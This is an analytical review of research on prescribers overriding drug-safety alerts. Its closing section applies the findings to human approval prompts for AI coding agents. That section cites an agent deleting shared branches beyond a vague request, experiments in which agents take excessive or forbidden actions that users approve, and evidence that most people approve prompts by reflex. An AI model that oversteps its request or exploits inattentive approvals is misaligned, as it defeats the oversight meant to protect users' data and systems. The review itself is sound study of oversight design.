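Whether an override is appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. In a three-year study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined appropriate. They judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, and 2.2% for suggestions to change a drug because of poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 68.2% of interaction alerts, and 62.0% of those overrides were appropriate, according to the table in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broader review of the evidence on prescribing software, also concludes that appropriateness depends largely on the type of alert.

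Whether an override is appropriate also varies with the severity of the alert. Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied an academic health centre that had recently installed a commercial ordering system. Some of its most serious interaction alerts had previously been hard stops. The new system let prescribers override them, and they did so 193 times in a year, or for 87.3% of such alerts. Reviewers judged one of the 193 overrides appropriate. In a sample of 371 overrides of other high-priority interaction alerts, they judged 68.7% appropriate.

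Edrees and colleagues found that 45.4% of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate, but their sample overrepresented the most serious alerts. They reviewed every override of those alerts and only about one in forty of the others. Weighting each group by its actual size raises the figure to about 68%.

When most alerts are irrelevant, a prescriber who overrides them all without reading them will usually be right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of 382 alerts, none of them for drug interactions, for 20 medicines whose warnings prescribers often overrode. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a physician who ignored every alert would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers picked those medicines because they expected the warnings to be less useful, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher across all medicines.

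Working pharmacists seem to apply a looser standard than researchers do. Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that hospital pharmacists at Leuven made a recommendation after only 3.2% of the overrides they checked, and physicians accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. A pharmacist who has to write to a colleague considers whether the patient needs something changed today, whereas a research reviewer checks whether the override met the criteria and may fail one that caused no trouble.

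### Harm after an override

If inappropriate overrides are worse decisions, patients should be harmed more often after them. The Boston intensive-care researchers tested this by following 2,448 overrides of five kinds of alert. In 1,636 cases the patient received the drug. Reviewers who didn't know whether the override had been judged appropriate then looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) that matched the warning.

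Researchers found 56 adverse drug events, at a rate of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. For interaction alerts alone, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives rates of 11.4 and 2.0. Edrees and colleagues found a smaller gap, with events after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes an earlier intensive-care study that also found more events after inappropriate overrides, but it identified only seven events in total.

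The link between wrong overrides and adverse events is probably real, but the intensive-care study may exaggerate its size. Most of its interaction overrides involved drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The reviewers considered the patient's QT interval before treatment when they judged the override, and they counted an interval above 500 milliseconds afterwards as an adverse event. A patient who started with a long interval was therefore more likely both to have the override judged wrong and to have an interval above 500 milliseconds later, whatever the new drug did. In the one life-threatening event, the patient arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds, received the antidepressant trazodone together with an HIV medicine that interacts with it, had a cardiac arrest, and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the override as only a possible cause of this event, and of 52 of the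 56 events overall.

Harm is also too rare for prescribers to learn from it which overrides were mistakes. About 89 of every 100 inappropriate interaction overrides in the study led to no recorded injury. Because appropriate overrides were far more common, the published rates imply that roughly 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate.

### What a three-second flag would find

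None of these studies timed the alerts. Two searches of PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, found no study that linked the dwell time of each override to a reviewer's verdict or the patient's outcome. One may exist elsewhere, but this is the main gap in the evidence. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with students, in which dwell time was unrelated to whether the response was correct.

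A hypothetical example shows what such a study would need to find before a hospital could use speed to identify bad overrides. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 overrides, of which 320 are inappropriate, close to the share Slight and colleagues found. It flags every alert closed in under 3 seconds. Suppose also that prescribers made 70% of the inappropriate overrides and 60% of the appropriate ones that quickly.

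| | Under 3 seconds | 3 seconds or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 224 | 96 | 320 |
| Appropriate | 408 | 272 | 680 |
| Total | 632 | 368 | 1,000 |
| Share inappropriate | 35% | 26% | 32% |

Of the 632 flagged overrides, 35% are inappropriate, compared with 32% of all overrides. The other 408 flagged overrides are appropriate. To find 100 inappropriate overrides, a pharmacist would have to read about 282 flagged charts, or 313 charts picked at random. If overrides led to harm at the intensive-care rates for interactions, harm would follow 5.3% of the flagged overrides and 5.0% of all overrides.

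The two percentages are guesses, so the next table varies them.

| Inappropriate overrides closed fast | Appropriate overrides closed fast | Flagged | Share of flagged that are inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 632 | 35% |
| 100% | 60% | 728 | 44% |
| 70% | 30% | 428 | 52% |
| 70% | 10% | 292 | 77% |
| 30% | 5% | 130 | 74% |
| 50% | 70% | 636 | 25% |

Catching every inappropriate override barely helps if prescribers also close most of the appropriate ones quickly. The flag works better when they take longer over appropriate overrides. For at least half of the flagged overrides to be inappropriate, the percentage of inappropriate overrides closed quickly has to be a little over twice the percentage of appropriate ones closed quickly (680 divided by 320, or 2.1). In the last row, prescribers are quick when they know the answer and slow when they are confused, so the flagged overrides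 are appropriate more often than average.

A flag that marks most overrides can't be precise when only 320 of these 1,000 are inappropriate. In Duke's hospitals, clinicians closed about 67% of all alerts in under 3 seconds. If prescribers closed these 1,000 overrides at the same pace, a 3-second flag would mark about 674, and at most 47% of those could be inappropriate. Interaction alerts may stay open longer, as the 8-second median at the American children's hospital suggests, and the flag would mark fewer overrides there. Nobody has measured whether those would be the inappropriate ones.

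A flag for quick overrides can mislead when it mixes kinds of alert, even if speed has nothing to do with judgement. Suppose a hospital has 500 overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, 2% of them inappropriate, and 500 of interaction alerts, 38% of them inappropriate, as in the inpatient study. Prescribers close 80% of the duplicate-drug alerts and 40% of the interaction alerts in under 3 seconds, and within each kind, appropriate and inappropriate overrides are equally fast. The flag marks 600 overrides, of which 84 (14%) are inappropriate, compared with 116 (29%) of the 400 slower ones. The slower overrides look worse only because a larger share of them concern interactions.

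A test should therefore compare overrides of the same alert, or at least of alerts of the same kind and severity, that take the same steps to close. It would also have to be large. With 158 inappropriate and 338 appropriate overrides, as in the sample that Slight and colleagues reviewed, a real gap between 70% and 60% would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time, and less often if each prescriber has a characteristic speed. But much of the work is already done, since reviewers choose their overrides from the same kind of log that dwell time comes from. Where that log holds both the opening and closing times, researchers would only need to add a column for dwell time.

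For now, severity is a much better guide than speed to whether an override is wrong. Of the 193 overrides of the most severe alerts that Edrees and colleagues studied, 192 were wrong, so a hospital could have flagged them all with only one error and without timing any of them.

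## Fatigue, habit or justified confidence

Severity may be the better guide to which overrides are wrong, but it doesn't explain why clinicians close so many alerts so quickly, and the remedy depends on the reason. Clinicians may have alert fatigue, dismiss the window out of habit, or be justifiably confident because they know the interaction well or have just checked the patient's results. Removing useless alerts or changing how alerts look might help with the first two, but neither is needed when the clinician already knows the answer.

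Fatigue, habit and justified confidence all lead to short dwell times. They differ in what we would expect to slow clinicians down and which alerts we would expect them to get wrong.

| Situation | Fatigue | Habit | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet shift instead of a busy one | Clinician takes longer | No change | Little change |
| The usual window, but with an unfamiliar and dangerous drug pair | Takes longer on a quiet shift, hardly any longer on a busy one | No change at first | Takes much longer |
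| A familiar drug pair in a new-looking window | No lasting change | Takes longer until the new window is familiar | Takes slightly longer, to find the buttons |
| Wrong overrides | More on busy shifts | Most alerts that deserved attention | Few, unless the clinician's knowledge is wrong |

These predictions are for each explanation in its pure form, and real clinicians may be tired, practised and well informed all at once.

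### Closing the window without deciding to

In *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2016) dispute the common assumption in research on override rates that clinicians read an alert and then judge it irrelevant. They think this is unlikely when clinicians see too many alerts. They argue that overriding becomes a habit, which a cue in the surroundings triggers with little conscious intention. Typing an old password for days after changing it is a similar habit.

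If overriding alerts is a habit, a clinician may override a warning that they would have agreed with had they read it. Cutting the number of alerts by a tenth would also do little to break the habit, because the remaining alerts would look the same and still trigger the click.

Part of the evidence for the theory is that the group saw doctors on ward rounds override alerts, mostly without reading them. This is good evidence that the doctors skipped the text, but weaker evidence that they did so out of habit. On a ward round, a junior doctor may be entering an order that a senior colleague has just decided on. One of the 20 junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described this: "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". An observer would see the junior doctor click through an unread alert, even though the senior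 colleague had considered the prescription a minute earlier.

Other doctors in those interviews described something much closer to habit, such as clicking through alerts automatically. Some said they had stopped after making a mistake or changing roles, but that the pattern was likely to return when nothing went wrong for a while. The effect of changing roles fits the theory well, since a new role also changes the surroundings that trigger the response. The effect of a mistake fits less well, because the alerts looked the same afterwards, yet the doctors paid attention to them.

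Timing data only partly support the theory. The physicians in the study by Wang and colleagues may have sped up partly because they remembered the patient, and the students in the laboratory experiment stayed too accurate to have been clicking purely automatically.

### Thirteen alerts and eighteen residents

Van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, tried to find out what prescribers were thinking when they closed an alert. They watched 18 residents at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam enter orders for six invented patients, then interviewed them about how they handled the alerts. The residents, 12 from internal medicine and six from surgery, thought they were testing how easy the system was to use. The room was noisy, and the researchers paged them or reminded them that time was short.

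The orders could set off 13 different alerts, eight of them for drug interactions. Residents should have overridden seven of the 13 and changed the order in response to the other six. They overrode 75% of the alerts that appeared. The researchers could judge 211 responses, including some in which a resident had seen the problem coming and prevented the alert, and they marked 63 (30%) as wrong. In 51 of these the resident did the wrong thing, and in the other 12 the resident did the right thing for a wrong reason.

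The researchers then sorted the 63 errors by the kind of thinking behind them. They called a response automatic if the resident hadn't noticed the alert or couldn't say why they had closed it. They called it rule-based if the resident applied a ready-made rule, such as "this combination is fine if we monitor blood pressure". The third group was responses that the resident had to work out or was unsure about. Forty errors were rule-based, 15 were in the third group, and only eight were automatic.

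So most of the wrong responses were based on a mistaken reason, which doesn't fit a picture of prescribers who click without thinking. But the interviews probably undercount automatic responses. Van der Sijs and colleagues accept that a resident may have clicked without thinking and made up a reason when asked, and when they were unsure which of two kinds of thinking lay behind a response, they chose the more deliberate one.

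The same problem affects another of their results. They classed only about 5% of responses as automatic, and 80% of those were wrong. This may overstate the danger of handling alerts by reflex, because an automatic override that happened to be right is easy to justify afterwards, and many such overrides may have been classed as rule-based.

Three of the eight automatic errors had a cause unrelated to fatigue or habit. An order for the painkiller diclofenac set off two interaction alerts in one window, one involving a blood-pressure drug and the other the antidepressant paroxetine. When the resident overrode the first, the text of the second appeared in the same place, and three residents never noticed it. The researchers suspect that prescribers think the button hasn't worked and press it again. The layout of the window was probably to blame, but in a log, the second alert would appear to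 close almost at once, like an extreme case of habit.

Problems like this also occur outside the laboratory. *Prescribers' interactions with medication alerts at the point of prescribing* (2012) draws on 102 hours of observations and interviews at a Veterans Affairs medical centre, where researchers watched 30 prescribers deal with 320 alerts. They concluded that the alert interface made it harder for prescribers to act on the warnings.

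### One resident in four

Van der Sijs and colleagues judged that five of the 18 residents (28%) showed signs of alert fatigue, based on their interview remarks. One said they were often inclined to click interaction alerts away quickly because so many were irrelevant. Another felt overwhelmed by alerts about the QT interval and had stopped taking them seriously. A surgical resident skipped all interaction alerts and cancelled orders only for overdose alerts. The other two complained about how many alerts they saw, which doesn't show that they paid them less attention.

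The 28% could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low. The researchers' definition counted automatic errors as a sign of fatigue, and a sixth resident made three of them. Including that resident would raise the share to a third. The definition also makes habit a symptom of fatigue, so the study can't show which of the two was responsible. Only 19 of the 90 residents invited took part, and the researchers found that surgical residents weren't very interested in prescribing. The residents who stayed away may well have been more tired of alerts than the participants.

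Even the residents who complained responded to some warnings. One test order contained a thousandfold overdose of digoxin, a heart drug, because someone had written milligrams instead of micrograms. All 18 residents handled it correctly, and 15 corrected the dose before the alert could appear. If the surgical resident's account is accurate, fatigue had led that resident to sort alerts by type and ignore interaction alerts in particular.

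Time pressure seems to have mattered less than the researchers intended. Eleven residents said it had no effect on them and two said it had a small one, while three said they would have consulted a textbook with more time. The residents also found the test room comparable to their usual workplace or quieter. The simulation may therefore have been too calm to produce the lapses that occur on a busy night shift.

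### Checks made before the alert appears

Confidence is difficult to observe because the clinician may finish thinking before the alert window opens. Reese, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018), in *When an Alert is Not an Alert*, looked for this earlier thinking in 10 pharmacists, who see more medication alerts than any other clinicians. They tracked the pharmacists' eyes during 567 verifications of prescribers' orders, then asked them to talk through what they had been thinking.

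The pharmacists spent an average of 3.9 seconds on each alert and changed no orders after seeing one. Reese and colleagues found that they had anticipated the alerts, made the appropriate checks and changes, and verified the orders before the alerts appeared, so they only had to close them. A hospital looking only at a log might conclude that they were ignoring the alerts. The pharmacists called 62% of the alerts unhelpful and 21% frustrating.

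The pharmacists also took 14 seconds longer on orders with alerts than on orders without them. If each of those orders set off a single alert, the alert took up about 4 of the 14 seconds and something else, perhaps the earlier checks, took up the other 10. That split is a guess, since three or four alerts on one order could take up all 14 seconds. Orders that set off alerts are also likely to involve more drugs or sicker patients, so they might take longer to check even without an alert.

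It is hard to say whether the alerts did any good. Reese and colleagues think they seem useful, even when they don't change an order. Pharmacists may check a patient's kidney function partly because they know the software will alert them about it. If so, a hospital that removed the alert because nobody acted on it might find that pharmacists checked less often. A hospital could test this by silencing the alert for some pharmacists and tracking how often they looked up the result.

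The study was a pilot with 10 participants, all of whom were being observed, and the results may not carry over to prescribers. Pharmacists see alerts when verifying orders, whereas prescribers see them while still writing the order. Still, prescribers sometimes anticipate an alert. The Rotterdam residents intentionally prevented 17 alerts, including the 15 for digoxin, and the Australian junior doctors said they could often tell which alert would appear from what they had just done in the system.

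### Alerts that clinicians know too well

If clinicians override alerts because they already know the content, they should be able to say which ones the hospital can do without. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked 18 physicians and six pharmacists about 24 kinds of interaction alert. These made up 72% of the 1,963 interaction alerts, of 86 kinds, that prescribers in the hospital had overridden in one month. The researchers showed each person the screens and full texts, and asked whether the hospital could turn each alert off everywhere without endangering patients.

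Most of the 24 people wanted to turn alerts off to reduce the overload. They often said that an alert was well known, wasn't serious or needed no further action, or that they already monitored the effect or intended it. But no more than 13 of them agreed to turn off any one alert, and opinions differed both between and within specialties.

Whether an interaction is "well known" therefore depends on the clinician who sees the alert. An interaction that a cardiologist deals with every day may be unfamiliar to a surgeon, so the same two-second override could be informed in one case and careless in the other. Van der Sijs and colleagues also found that the alerts prescribers overrode most often were the ones more people wanted to turn off. One would expect this if clinicians override alerts they have good reason to think useless, but also if they were simply annoyed by the alerts they saw most.

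A clinician can also recognize an alert without knowing whether it applies to the patient. One of the Australian doctors read an alert properly the first time, but by the next day had forgotten which drugs it mentioned. "I just know that this is not relevant to me," the doctor said. The doctor was confident in a general rule about the alert, which may not hold for every patient.

In the Rotterdam simulation, only three of the 18 residents correctly handled an alert about captopril and a diuretic. Captopril, a blood-pressure drug, can cause a severe fall in blood pressure when a patient who already takes a diuretic such as furosemide starts on it. Adding the diuretic second is not a problem, but the software warned about the pair in either order, so most of these alerts were false alarms. In the test case the patient was already on furosemide, and the captopril dose was four times what it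 should have been. Most of the residents who got it wrong applied a rule, for instance that this is a standard combination. That rule had probably been right for nearly all the alerts of this kind they had seen on the ward.

### Why a short time fits all three

Van der Sijs and colleagues, observing from the same room, could easily spot a resident who was working out an answer, because the decision took a relatively long time and the resident muttered about options or looked something up. They found it very difficult to tell from observation alone whether a response was automatic or a quick application of a rule, and had to rely on the interviews. A log contains much less than they saw. A long dwell time may therefore indicate deliberation, if the clinician was at the screen, but a short one could be either a reflex or a correct judgement made at once.

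Deliberation didn't guarantee a good answer either, though it would have produced reassuringly long dwell times. Residents did badly on a case involving an overdose of valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that the fictional patient was taking for nerve pain. Few of them knew the drug well, and most of the errors came from residents who were reasoning through the case. Five accepted the maximum dose given in the alert, which was too high for nerve pain.

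The explanations can also all apply to the same person, and even to the same click. A resident might learn, correctly, that a certain alert is almost always a false alarm, and after closing it fifty times stop reading the drug names. On a busy night, the tired resident might then close a similar-looking alert out of habit, even though it names a different pair of drugs and the earlier experience doesn't apply to it.

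The Australian interviews suggest another route to quick overrides, in which some doctors, or doctors facing some types of alert, gradually began overriding quickly to avoid the effort of making sense of the warnings. They found long, confusing alerts tiring and quick dismissals efficient. If this is common, a rise in dwell time could mean that fatigue is getting worse.

Clinicians can report only what they are aware of. In *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, a survey about one organisation's alerts, prescribers reported that they saw too many alerts and didn't always read them, and many said they felt alert fatigue. They may be right, but someone who closes alerts by reflex is unlikely to know how often they do it. The interview study recommends combining system data with clinicians' own reports, which seems sensible as long as nobody treats either as conclusive.

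### Observations that could separate them

A better approach is to change the alert or the situation and see whether the same clinician responds differently. Suppose a hospital adds a dangerous drug pair to its alerts, shown in the usual window and closed with the usual click. It can compare how long each clinician spends on the new pair with that clinician's median time for familiar pairs. Clinicians who read the drug names should take longer on the new pair. If a clinician doesn't, the hospital can check how many alerts they had already seen that day. Clinicians who slow down on quiet days but not on busy ones are probably overloaded, and those who never slow down are probably responding by habit.

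The steps needed to close the alert must stay the same. Changing the alert's appearance is a weaker test, and its effect may wear off. One Australian doctor said that colour and typeface stop mattering "once you've had it pop up 20 times in one day".

When a log has no timing data, the override decisions themselves can be studied instead. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Doctors who overrode purely by reflex would do so equally often for every patient. However, the sickest patients may receive different drugs and set off more valid alerts, so the doctors may have been responding to the alerts rather than to how ill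 the patient was.

Eye tracking can show whether a clinician looked at the part of the alert that matters. At an ordinary reading speed, two words take about half a second, so a clinician could read the names of two drugs and close the window in well under two seconds. Eye tracking would distinguish that clinician from one who looked only at the button. It would also record checks made before the alert, as it did for the pharmacists. The trial behind *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* used the method on a larger scale than the pilot, tracking each participant's eyes through 200 checks of dispensed medicines. It is still impractical for a whole hospital, and people who know their eyes are being tracked may read more carefully than usual.

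Actions recorded in the chart are easier to collect. In an analysis of overridden alerts in van der Sijs's thesis, doctors could have responded to 36% of them by ordering a blood level or another laboratory test, and whether they did could be checked in a log. Half of the Rotterdam residents said they would order an electrocardiogram after overriding a QT alert, but an earlier study by the same research group found that doctors rarely record one in practice.

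The results from the pharmacists suggest looking at the minutes before the alert as well. If a physician opened the patient's potassium results and then overrode a potassium warning in two seconds, the override was probably informed. Not opening the results proves much less, since the physician may have heard them on the ward round. Looking up a drug in a reference work is another visible sign of care. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) links fewer checks of this kind to more errors. The paper is about relying too much on the software, so accepting an alert quickly can be dangerous too, as with the valproic acid dose.

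Finally, researchers can watch how clinicians respond to alerts that are certainly correct. A confident clinician should stop for them, while one who overrides out of habit should override them at about the usual rate. The digoxin overdose alert was such a case, and every resident stopped for it. Prescribers did much worse with the most serious interaction alerts in the study by Edrees and colleagues, and if the study's reviewers were right, confidence can hardly explain those overrides. But a single clinician sees few of these alerts, so the test works better for a department than for an individual.

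### Measuring alert fatigue

Research on alert fatigue has mostly done without such tests. The only review with a working measure of fatigue that Ray and colleagues found used the number of alerts, which may cause fatigue but doesn't show whether anyone is fatigued. Twelve of their 22 reviews reported this number, while ten reported override rates and ten reported acceptance rates. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and two reported response time. (A third reported the "time to process alerts", which may be much the same thing.)

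Ray and colleagues argue that comparing override rates across types of alert can help show whether clinicians are too fatigued to tell alerts apart. If they were, they would override every type at a similar rate, and the type with the most relevant warnings would have the most inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues cite a study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. They think this suggests that prescribers were still distinguishing between types but underestimated interactions in particular, through misjudgement or because the alerts were badly designed. In that case, showing fewer interaction alerts would help less than making their severity clearer, and it might remove some that patients need.

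The argument is strongest if fatigue affects all alerts equally, which not everyone assumes. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as desensitisation to one particular type of alert, and adds that it may spread to other types. A clinician fatigued by interaction alerts alone would override different types of alert at different rates.

Override rates can also differ between alert types when there is a good deal of general fatigue. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 duplicate-drug alerts and 60 of every 100 interaction alerts deserve an override. Attentive clinicians judge every alert correctly, while fatigued clinicians dismiss some of both types without reading them.

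| Share dismissed unread | Duplicate alerts: overridden | Duplicate alerts: right response | Interaction alerts: overridden | Interaction alerts: right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Half | 97.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 100% | 60% |

When clinicians dismiss half of the alerts unread, the gap between the two override rates shrinks from 35 to 17.5 percentage points. The rates become equal only when clinicians read none of the alerts. A shrinking gap is a more useful sign than equal rates, but a hospital can detect it only if it knows what the gap was before.

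For that reason, Ray and colleagues propose first measuring a baseline of how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, judged against explicit criteria. They would define alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall from that baseline, after allowing for other influences on how clinicians respond. The fall has to last because a flu season or a staff shortage can also distract people for a few weeks. Ray and colleagues describe the idea as hypothetical and say researchers still need to check whether such falls go along with too many alerts, irrelevant alerts, mental overload or distrust.

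The measure has an advantage over override rates and dwell time, since clinicians who become faster and more often right would not count as fatigued. But in the example, the share of right responses to duplicate-drug alerts drops by only five points even when clinicians stop reading them, so the measure would barely register fatigue for alerts that are almost always wrong. The measure also doesn't separate fatigue from habit, because both lower the share of right responses. As a partial solution, the one review that gave a working measure proposed that future studies measure mental workload or desensitisation separately and count inappropriate overrides as fatigue only when one of these is present.

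Finding the baseline may be the hardest part. In a hospital that has shown the same alerts for ten years, any decline probably happened long ago. Clinicians at Duke took only about two months to settle into a faster pace with a new alert, so researchers would have to start with the first weeks of a new alert or with newly arrived residents. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in appropriate responses from 80% to 70%, they would have to judge about 290 responses from each period by chart review, and more if a few clinicians supplied most of the responses. If dwell times for those alerts fell while the share of appropriate responses held steady, the hospital could reasonably attribute the extra speed to learning.

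## What the alert record implies for prompts that ask people to approve an AI agent's actions

Software developers now face a version of the prescriber's problem. A coding agent, an AI program that writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer, often asks for confirmation before certain steps. Suppose a developer tells an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. A branch may exist only on the developer's machine or also on a server shared with colleagues. The agent searches the shared server, picks the branches whose names fit a pattern, and shows the developer the command that would delete them. The developer can approve the command, approve every command of that kind from now on, or refuse.

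Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. The request was vague, and the person may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

A log of such prompts would allow the same calculations as a hospital log if it recorded when each prompt appeared, when the developer answered, what the answer was, the kind of action, and how many prompts of that kind the developer had already seen. Here is an invented example of one morning's log.

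| Prompt | Shown | Answered | Time open | Earlier prompts of this kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Run the project's tests | 10:02:11 | 10:02:12 | 1 s | 41 | Approve |
| B. Run "python3 setup.py" | 10:04:30 | 10:04:32 | 2 s | 12 | Approve |
| C. Delete 14 branches on the shared server | 10:09:05 | 10:09:14 | 9 s | 0 | Approve |
| D. Install a software package | 10:15:40 | 10:37:40 | 22 min | 3 | Approve |

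People's answers to approval prompts need to be interpreted as carefully as their response times. A developer who refuses a command may object to that command or to the agent's whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that tools let users say which they mean. Hospital logs are ambiguous in a similar way, because a recorded override may come from a prescriber who agreed with the alert and planned to stop the older drug.

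Few development teams seem to keep such a log. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did. The companies that make the agents are probably better placed to study approvals than the teams that use them.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Both rates are close to the override rates for drug-interaction alerts and ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, since careful users would also approve nearly every command if almost all of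 them were safe.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it offers before starting work, which Anthropic contrasts with the 3% of approval prompts they refuse. Some of the gap must come from what people are being asked, rather than how much attention they pay. They can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one, but they have little reason to want an alternative to a command that runs the tests.

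Developers' own accounts suggest that they look closely at some actions and not others. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not clearly more careful with approvals. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

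Developers who knew about the risks didn't review more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more freely, though the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these figures are self-reported, and developers who approve by reflex may not notice doing it.

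Experiments can show whether people approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through an invented day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had requested. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

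The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most excessive actions still reached them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make these people more careful with each one. This is only weak evidence against alert fatigue, because 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts.

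### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic also ran a larger test, with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

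Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a second AI model screens each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The software developer Simon Willison points out that it would still have let through the other 11%.

The testers did far worse than the 18 residents in Rotterdam, all of whom handled the digoxin overdose correctly, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Most of the residents spotted the overdose before the alert appeared, and they were doing a simulated version of their own job. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have cared mainly about finishing. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial reason to welcome a poor human score. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain if most testers were reading the prompts.

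Testers refused the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people, and the drop may not reflect the falling attention that the alert studies tried to measure. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster, or more willing to approve, from the start.

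### How long people take to answer

Anthropic gives no decision times, so its experiment can't show whether the testers who refused had looked at the prompt for longer. No maker of a coding agent appears to have published how long people take to answer prompts in real use, so the available times come from experiments. Yan found that standing rules didn't reliably reduce the total time participants spent intervening once the time spent writing the rules was included.

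Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, report times for individual decisions. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the violation.

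Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs, 20 people to a design.

| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
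| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

In the first three rows, people take longer and make fewer mistakes with forbidden requests, but the extra time may not be what helped. The short description left out the user's restriction and the file's history, so a volunteer who studied it for a minute would have known no more than one who answered in ten seconds. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, some commercial products have asked people whether to allow an action without giving any context.

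The last two rows break the pattern. Both designs showed the same facts, but volunteers answered about 5 seconds faster with the one arranged around the consequence and approved fewer forbidden requests. The redesigned alerts that Russ and colleagues tested had a similar effect on prescribers. The improvement in approvals is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The difference in time is a little more certain, though its interval goes as low as 0.1 seconds.

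These medians combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the people who answered quickly within one design were the ones who approved forbidden requests. That comparison is also missing for drug alerts.

### Why a single cut-off in seconds fails

If a company tried to catch careless approvals by flagging every answer that took less than some number of seconds, which answers it flagged would depend mostly on which of the four designs above people used. A cut-off at 35 seconds would flag more than half of the answers to the consequence display and fewer than half of those to the time-ordered log, although people using the log approved more forbidden requests.

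The cut-off does no better within one developer's morning. In the invented log, a 3-second limit flags prompts A and B and passes C and D. But the developer had already approved the exact command in prompt A 41 times, so one second was enough to recognise it.

Prompt B is harder to judge. Its two words take about half a second to read, but they only tell the computer to run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this command as an example of a prompt that looks routine and authorises anything. The developer could have spent ten seconds on the prompt without learning more, because the information was in the file. If they had opened the file beforehand, two seconds would have been enough.

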